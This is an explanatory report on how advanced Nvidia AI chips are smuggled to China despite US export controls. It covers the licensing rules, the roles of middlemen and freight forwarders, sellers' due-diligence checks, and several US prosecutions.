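# Smuggling of advanced AI chips to China: routes, middlemen and the price of tighter enforcement

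## What the export rules forbid and what counts as smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has presumed that applications should be refused. Chinese technology firms still want the chips, largely because domestic products do not yet match them for training AI models. Middlemen meet part of that demand by buying chips in countries where the purchase is lawful, or looks lawful, and sending them on to China without a licence. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, denied for years that its products were getting past the controls. According to The Straits Times' *‘We love you, Jensen’*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that they had.

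Chinese companies also get computing power from American chips in ways that don't involve smuggling, but press accounts often confuse these with smuggling. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the hardware and the rules.

### Chips, servers and H100-equivalents

An AI chip does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. Nvidia's A100 is the oldest chip that still turns up in smuggling cases. The H100 and H200 belong to the later Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to the Blackwell generation, on sale since 2024. The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export limits at the time.

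Chips of this class usually work in groups of eight, connected by fast links inside an AI server, a machine that also contains ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell assemble these servers around Nvidia's chips. Buyers can use a server in a way they can't use eight loose chips, so the trade deals in servers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report of November 2026, gives the H200 price on the unofficial Chinese market as more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, per eight-chip server. US export controls cover both the advanced chips and the servers that contain them, under two neighbouring entries in the control list, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

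Chip counts can mislead because a B200 performs far more computation than an A100. Analysts therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in units of one H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI hardware, bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. On that scale, 60 A100s equal 19 H100-equivalents. One batch of about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, equals about 141,000, which makes a B200 worth roughly two and a half H100s if the other half count as one each. The measure excludes memory, so an H200 scores about the same as an H100, although its faster memory is much of the reason buyers prefer it.

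### What the control attaches to

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It requires a licence for exports to certain places and to certain companies. The places include mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, along with the other countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations group with China in Country Group D:5. They also include the countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 and, since 19 November 2026, five more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that Hong Kong counts as China for this purpose, so shipping a B200 server there without a licence breaks the rule even if the server never reaches the mainland. The requirement also covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China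 or another Group D:5 country. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore subject to the same licence requirement as its parent in Shenzhen.

American controls also apply to an item after it has left the country. The 2018 statute behind the rules covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, where the user or the use changes. If a server goes from Texas to a company in Singapore, which sells it to another company there, which ships it to Shenzhen, those steps are an export, a transfer and a re-export. Each can need a licence, even if the people who carry out the last two have never dealt with an American.

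Many of the chips never enter the United States, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them for Nvidia. US law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that factories abroad make with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed H200 licence applications case by case, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau (Federal Register, 2026). It kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and transfers of the same chips. Two identical H200s can therefore end up in the same Beijing data centre, one shipped from the United States with a licence and the other bought in Kuala Lumpur with almost no chance of getting one.

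### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS tightened and expanded the controls on 17 October 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20, and Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of that chip, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government intervened again.

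In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well. The Trump administration lifted the restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself, so lawful shipments to China needed the consent of both governments.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect for chips with a total processing performance (BIS's measure of computing power) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must show that American buyers will not wait longer as a result, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and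 the Chinese recipient must screen remote users of the chips. The chips also face a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing let in the first deliveries under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, several large internet companies had received about 10,000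 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve imports in volume. Beijing wanted to limit its reliance on American technology, but the shortage sent buyers to intermediaries and pushed up unofficial prices.

The figure of 600,000 should be treated with some caution because it comes from two unnamed people. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Epoch AI's list of cases implies a price of about $25,000 per H100, so that sum would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, and Kessler had described earlier shipments as negligible. Washington had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. The stockpile figure may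 therefore partly reflect approvals, or chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sold, but the public numbers are not enough to tell.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she did not say whether the halt was permanent. At the start of December 2026, US regulations provided a route for exporting H200 chips to China but none for Blackwell chips. Nvidia had stopped using the H200 route, and the Chinese government was admitting H200s in small lots.

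Two days after Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a different gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. Until then, an ordinary Malaysian company could buy an H100 server without a licence. The rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

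### What resembles smuggling

In estimates such as Epoch AI's, smuggling means physically moving a restricted chip into China without the required US licence. Diversion is broader and covers any chip that leaves the buyer, place or use declared at its sale. If a Malaysian company declares a server for its own data centre and then passes it to a Chinese-owned firm next door, the server has been diverted, probably unlawfully, but not smuggled into China.

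Transshipment means that goods pass through an intermediate country on the way to their destination. Hong Kong and Singapore lawfully handle large amounts of such cargo, including the H200s waiting in Hong Kong under American licences. Taking one of those chips into mainland China without Beijing's approval would breach Chinese import policy, but not necessarily the American rule. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say whether those chips had American licences.

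Resale inside China is harder to classify because Chinese and US law treat it differently. Epoch AI states that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and The Insider cites a Washington Post report of traders at the Huaqiangbei electronics market in Shenzhen openly offering servers with eight B300s. Neither account establishes that the servers were imported lawfully under Chinese customs rules. Under US law, a change of hands inside China is a transfer that can need a licence. A sale by a Shenzhen dealer may therefore be legal in China but breach a US rule that American officials can hardly enforce there.

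Renting chips remotely is the largest of these practices that resemble smuggling. A Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre, so only data crosses a border. BIS used to advise that selling computing power fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and doubts whether BIS has the statutory power for everything in the new rule, because the agency had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

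Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, or several linked ones, will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which is fewer than a hundred servers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

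The total for smuggling depends heavily on whether renting counts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Counting both as smuggling would make it look more than five times as large. The forecast assumed the rules as they stood before November.

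### Three cases

A dealer might sell a server to a genuine Malaysian company, which uses it for some months and then sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. If the first sale took place before 19 November 2026 and the dealer did not know of a Chinese buyer, it was lawful without a licence. The shipment to Shenzhen is a re-export that does need a licence. Without one, the Malaysian company has smuggled the server and may face criminal penalties, even though it is a real business that used the machine. Those facts do make the scheme harder to prove against the dealer, whose liability depends on what he knew. After 19 November, the first sale would need a licence too, as would a resale to another company inside Malaysia.

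If a Chinese firm uses a server that stays in Malaysia, this is never smuggling, because no chip enters China, but it can still be a violation. If the firm buys the server through a local subsidiary, the headquarters test applies and the purchase needs a licence. If it rents, whether a licence is needed depends on the date and the amount of computing power. BIS now maintains that an older rule already required a licence wherever a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS also considers it an in-country transfer when a data centre buys chips for local customers and later turns them over to Chinese ones above that threshold, even though the machines have not moved.

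Of the three cases, chips bought before the ban are the easiest to get wrong. A Chinese company that imported H20s in 2024 did so lawfully, so an H20 in a Chinese server room today is not evidence of smuggling. The rules apply according to when a chip is shipped, however, and an early purchase does not protect a late shipment. A Chinese buyer who paid for A100s in early 2022, left them in a Singapore warehouse and sent for them in 2024 would have needed a licence. BIS sometimes makes limited exceptions, as in the November rule, which lets qualifying shipments already on their way finish under the old terms within 30 days. Washington has barred the sale of Blackwell chips to China since they first appeared, so a B200 server in Shenzhen can be presumed to have arrived without a licence unless someone produces one.

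## The middlemen between chip designer and Chinese buyer

A B200 server that ends up in Shenzhen starts out in an ordinary commercial supply chain, where most firms sell to ordinary customers. Smuggling usually begins when someone resells a server that has already passed one seller's checks.

### From chip to data centre

Nvidia sells its chips to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, which sell some of the finished machines to distributors that hold stock for a region. Distributors supply resellers, which find the end customers and often install the machines. These customers may be universities, companies with their own server rooms, or cloud providers that rent out computing power. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that this chain was "very complicated and very vast", with "all sorts of leakages", according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI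 chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. He said Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but sees very little of what happens after that.

A small buyer may be three or four sales away from Nvidia. Large buyers skip the distributor and the reseller. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought directly from Nvidia and from the server maker Aivres. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Wire China reported that Hao Global, a Houston shell company, bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a single pass-through company. Long chains make servers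 harder to trace, but the biggest alleged leaks came through short chains, in which the seller dealt directly with the suspect buyer.

Chinese end users can also bypass some middlemen by setting up a shell company abroad and buying the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips (range 57% to 96%) pass through brokers and vendors in the Chinese market. The estimate is based partly on the known diversion cases, all of which involved middlemen. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may overstate the share, because journalists have a much harder time finding a scheme that stays inside one company.

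### Who does what in a smuggling scheme

Court filings and press investigations describe a handful of jobs, and one person can hold several of them.

A front company places the order in its own name, so that the seller has an acceptable customer on file. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a Florida firm with no legitimate role in the chip industry, did this from September 2023 to November 2025, using fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises that indictment and a complaint against ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after the first licence requirement. Whoever controls a front company knows that the declared buyer is not the real one, although a person who only lends a name may know less. The money comes from China. Janford allegedly received nearly $4 million by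 wire, and a Verge report carried by TechYes describes nearly $2 million of payments from Janford to one American reseller. The operator presumably keeps some of what is left after paying for the chips. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, has pleaded guilty in a separate case, in which he received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

The broker matches a Chinese customer with a supply of chips, and knows the most of any middleman because they find the customer. Brokers make their money from the difference between the buying and selling prices. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. These figures come from investigative reporting and have not been tested in court. The difference is not all profit, since it also has to pay for transport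 and the other participants.

Freight forwarders arrange transport and customs papers, ordinarily for a fee per shipment. They usually see only the sender, the recipient and the declared contents, so how much a forwarder must have suspected depends on the paperwork. In the ALX case, more than 20 shipments went to forwarders in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder, and the complaint alleges that the documents named forwarders as the final users. A forwarder that sees itself listed as the final user would almost certainly notice that something is wrong, but one that moves a crate marked "adapters" might not. At the smallest scale, individuals carry chips in their luggage. Semafor retells a Wall Street Journal account of a Chinese student who earned $600 for taking six chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, through Singapore customs.

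Warehouses and data centres provide an address for the chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, the US investigation that led to Hsu, prosecutors allege that people at several American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand. Those workers would have seen the original labels. A data-centre host, who if honest earns rent for space and power, can tell whether servers are running and whether they are later removed. In the Supermicro indictment, the pass-through company allegedly lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it ordered, which a visitor could have checked.

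Vendors inside China sell the chips to final users at a markup. They may not know much about how the chips got there, and because resale is lawful in China, they have little reason to ask.

### How a seller checks a customer

American exporters call their checks on customers due diligence. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out what the agency expects for AI chips, adding to older general advice.

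A seller first checks the customer's name, address and line of business, and gets a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. BIS recommends checking the date of incorporation too, since a company formed after October 2022 may exist because of the controls. The seller must also find out who owns the customer, because of the headquarters test.

The seller then asks for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the servers, where and for what. BIS suggests that customers who intend to resell name the next buyer and promise to pass the export rules on to them. A data centre should also confirm in writing that it has the power, cooling and space to run the machines. These assurances depend on the signatory's honesty. Lenovo told The Wire China that its sale to Hsu's company was a standard domestic one, to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance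 assurances. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

The seller then screens every party to the deal against the US government's lists of restricted companies and people, and looks for addresses that match or are next to a listed one. This works for known offenders, but a front company registered last month is not on any list, so the seller learns more from its date of incorporation than from the screening.

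Red flags are facts that should make a seller suspicious. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a customer who declines routine installation, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination and, for AI chips, a buyer with almost no online presence. A seller who encounters a red flag must inquire and weigh the answers. If the answers do not explain it, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application.

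The last step is a site visit, which BIS calls a best practice, though it suggests independent auditors as an alternative. In December 2025 Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025) that its repeated visits to Megaspeed had produced "no evidence of diversion". A year later, Huang told the senators that Nvidia had suspended shipments to Megaspeed after learning that it could not open certain boxes at one site. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips, and its list excludes attempts known to have failed.

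Sellers used to apply these steps mainly to exports. After Operation Gatekeeper, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) advised clients to identify the end user and consider asking for certificates even when the buyer is in the United States. CBS News has since found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States resold or leased advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

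### Does each link check only the next?

One possible reason smuggling survives these checks is that each firm looks only at its immediate customer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, provides much of the support for this explanation.

Unless a red flag appears, BIS imposes no general duty on exporters to "go behind" what a customer states. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, and although BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, it is reportedly reluctant to. Further checks cost money and may lose a sale, so Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have reason to do the minimum. A seller also loses sight of a server once the buyer resells it, as Huang himself said, and no authority watches the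 whole chain on the sellers' behalf. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. If all of this holds, a smuggler has to satisfy only one seller once, and the server can then be resold with a history that looks legitimate.

The legal premise is weaker than it looks, because BIS also lists as a red flag any order in which the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and mentions advanced computing items as a category where a seller would normally know who that is. A company selling AI servers therefore has reason to stop a sale if it doesn't know who its buyer's customer is. The premise seems to describe sellers' habits better than it describes the law. The Supermicro case also fits the argument badly. If the charges are true, the sellers' own employees knew where the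 servers were going, so requiring them to look one link further down the chain would have changed nothing.

Nvidia rejects this account. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The Verge that the export system was "rigorous and comprehensive", that even small secondary sales of older products faced strict review, and that building data centres from smuggled parts made no technical or economic sense. The company also says it sells only to known partners and gives diverted products no support or updates. In May 2025, Huang pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, which can hold 72 of its chips, weighs nearly two tons, and said that customers "monitor themselves very carefully", Fortune reported.

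Some of this is persuasive. A buyer without support or updates is at a real disadvantage, and a two-ton cabinet can't be carried in a suitcase. But in August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with using forklifts and shipping containers to move Nvidia systems to China, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Business Times. Eight-chip servers are also far smaller than the machine Huang described. The same investigation found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees were on its trade compliance team, and that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on an internal block list by that summer.

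On customers monitoring themselves, senators told the Commerce Department in a March 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Nvidia cannot outsource its due diligence. Huang's admission in December that smuggling happens is also hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence in those customers.

### The last link, inside China

Sellers in China advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and an eight-chip server cost around $300,000.

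Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of single cards, which implies roughly 100,000 H100s in all as of December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Their caution is justified, since two dealers can advertise the same servers and a dealer can advertise servers he only hopes to obtain. Epoch AI still has to use vendor counts of this kind as an input to its estimate of the total trade.

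Some vendors operate on a much larger scale. In May 2025, several distributors began selling B200s to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the American ban on the H20 that spring and summer.

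Public buyers leave better records than private ones because they publish their contracts. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, examined Chinese procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11,942,350 yuan, or about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, ordered four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

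Fifty-six chips, at about $30,000 each, would fill seven servers. C4ADS maintains that its findings understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents, and it repeats this in its fuller study, published in September 2026. But a contract for a sale inside China does not show when the chip crossed the border, and importers could lawfully have brought in A100s before October 2022.

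WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found a wider network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries, in more than 3,800 military and government procurement records (Costello, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia responded to research on Chinese military purchases by saying that an advanced AI system usually needs at least a hundred thousand chips, so the quantities in these documents are minuscule. That is a fair point about volume, but private AI companies, which buy far more computing power than universities do, don't publish tenders. Even when state bodies openly buy only a few dozen chips, someone has to supply them.

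### The reseller who asks nothing

Suppose a reseller in Texas sells four B200 servers to a new company in Houston. The customer pays on time, the reseller never asks where the machines will run, and the servers end up in Shenzhen. The reseller is a middleman whether or not he broke the law, because he bought and resold chips on their way to the final user. His best legal defence is that he suspected nothing.

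BIS's rule protects a seller who comes across nothing suspicious, but a reseller of AI servers has at least a delivery address and the name of whoever paid. If the address belongs to a freight forwarder, or the money came from a Hong Kong company that appears nowhere in the order, he has a red flag whether he asked for the information or not. Under the 2025 guidance, an unknown installation address is also a red flag, so he can't avoid one by not asking. If he told his staff to keep customers from discussing the destination, BIS would call it self-blinding and usually treat it as an aggravating factor. The legal definition of knowledge, quoted on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, includes a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

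The Texas reseller's defence is much stronger if the buyer is an established firm with a working data centre that decides a year later to resell its chips, because questions at the time of sale would have turned up nothing. Questions would not necessarily have stopped Hsu either, since he gave Lenovo false assurances. But a seller who asks and is lied to has a signed document that investigators can later use against the buyer, while the Texas reseller has only an invoice.

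## Transshipment through trading companies and freight forwarders

In most of the smuggling cases American prosecutors have brought, a small trading company, which buys goods to resell, shipped the servers to a third country, and a freight forwarder moved them on to China.

In these schemes, a trading company falsely tells the seller that a firm in a country such as Malaysia will use the servers. That firm may be a front company, or a freight forwarder posing as the customer. The shipping papers name the same country, so the export appears to need no licence. After the crate arrives, a forwarder sends it to Hong Kong or the mainland, sometimes with its contents mislabelled.

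The first leg is lawful only if the exporter believes the stated destination is the final one. Someone who ships a server to Kuala Lumpur knowing it will go on to Shenzhen is exporting to China without a licence, and US prosecutors charge it that way. They therefore have to prove what the exporter knew, usually with bank records and messages.

### Why the goods pass through these countries

Before the November 2026 rule, sending a server to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally required no licence. In one Los Angeles case, the shipping papers appeared valid when the goods left for Malaysia or Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security chose all three countries, plus Indonesia and Brazil, for the new requirement because it believes they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

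The licence rules don't explain every route. From late 2023, exporters generally needed a licence to send advanced chips to Vietnam too, because it belongs to Country Group D:1. Hong Kong, which the rules treat as part of China, usually appears in these cases as the last stop before the mainland or as the base of a company that pays for or handles the chips. Taiwan is more often a starting point, because Nvidia and Supermicro have sales offices there and a distributor can sell a server that has never been in the United States.

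Lawful trade also provides cover for smuggling. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. The gap is therefore a poor measure of smuggling, but it does mean that orders placed in Singapore for delivery elsewhere are routine. Shipments of AI servers to Kuala Lumpur are also routine, because Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

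Few officials can inspect the shipments. BIS has had only a handful of officers in the region, and local customs officers enforce their own country's laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, although Wong promised firm action against businesses that use Singapore to get round them. Shipping an accurately labelled server to Hong Kong may therefore break an American rule without breaking any rule that local customs officers enforce.

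### Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, a suburb of Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, they exported AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. A shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones went to forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of the companies that supposedly received the goods paid ALX for them. Firms in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors also allege that the label on the December shipment misdescribed the chips.

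The mismatch between deliveries and payments was strong evidence. Agents who searched the company's office in the summer of 2025 also found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the controls. Geng and Yang faced up to 20 years in prison. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national on 12 June 2026 to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The US attorney's office in that case had charged Geng and Yang, so the defendant is probably one of them, but this is unconfirmed.

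Greg Lui's alleged scheme followed the same route on a larger scale. Lui, 38, owns Earthmade Computer, a server business in the City of Industry, also near Los Angeles. Federal authorities arrested him on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors allege that from 2023 to 2024 he smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named acceptable users in those countries (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

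Prosecutors say Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and that a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). It is unclear why the co-conspirator would have told an official this.

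Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move goods rather than buy them, so the payments suggest that the two were passing on a customer's money. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Lui faces up to 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. At the start of December 2026, the case was two months old and the charges were still unproven.

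### Janford Realtor

The Florida front company Janford Realtor bought chips on a much smaller scale. Prosecutors describe four attempts to export them through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, those chips have about as much computing power as 127 H100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two attempts, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

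Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford, which never took part in a property transaction despite its name. They face charges alongside Jing Chen, a Chinese national on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the indictment describes Raymond as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. If the charges against him are true, the person best placed to question Janford's orders was part of the conspiracy.

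Authorities arrested all four in November 2025, but the Justice Department didn't explain in its announcement how agents discovered the scheme. Agents must have known about it before it ended, because they stopped two shipments. Ho was charged with the most counts, including nine of money laundering. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes still described the Janford case as an allegation. It counted 14 defendants across five American prosecutions and reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but didn't say which defendants most of these outcomes applied to.

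### Relabelling inside the United States

In the Operation Gatekeeper case, the deception began before the chips left the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to The Wire China's account of his plea agreement. The sale was domestic, so it needed no export licence.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. CyberScoop gives $160 million as the value of the chips that Hsu's company sold to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least that much between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department's version fits the other figures better, and some of the chips probably never left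 the United States. Hao Global received about $50 million from China, roughly a third of the total, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

Two other men face charges connected to the scheme. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly worked with people who obtained chips through straw purchasers (buyers who secretly act for someone else). The purchasers claimed the customers were American or in countries where exports needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly relabelled the chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described them as generic computer parts.

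Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that he helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly directed discussions about a story that would get it released. He was arrested on 28 November 2025, and he and Gong were in custody that December.

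Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. The cases against his alleged associates have moved more slowly. In June, Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed the trial in a Houston chip-smuggling case, presumably this one. He also withdrew his demand that the Justice Department produce internal White House records about President Trump's decision to let vetted Chinese customers buy advanced chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The policy change is awkward for prosecutors, but it doesn't legalise earlier exports.

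### An order that two suppliers reported

Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy far more servers than Janford did, and failed to get any. Prosecutors say the three began working together in May 2023 and coordinated in a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". That October, English allegedly ordered 750 servers worth $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The declared buyers were companies in Thailand. One supplier's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

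Nvidia and Supermicro alerted federal law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal's account of the criminal complaint. Among the American cases, this is the clearest example of sellers' checks working as intended, and it helps balance the picture given by the Supermicro indictment.

The orders had collapsed by February 2024, but the three apparently kept trying. In an exchange that prosecutors later filed in court, Kelly allegedly drafted a message in March seeking new partners, including some who could pose as the buyer. Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly said that they had already told other people, Zheng answered that nobody could use talk as evidence against them.

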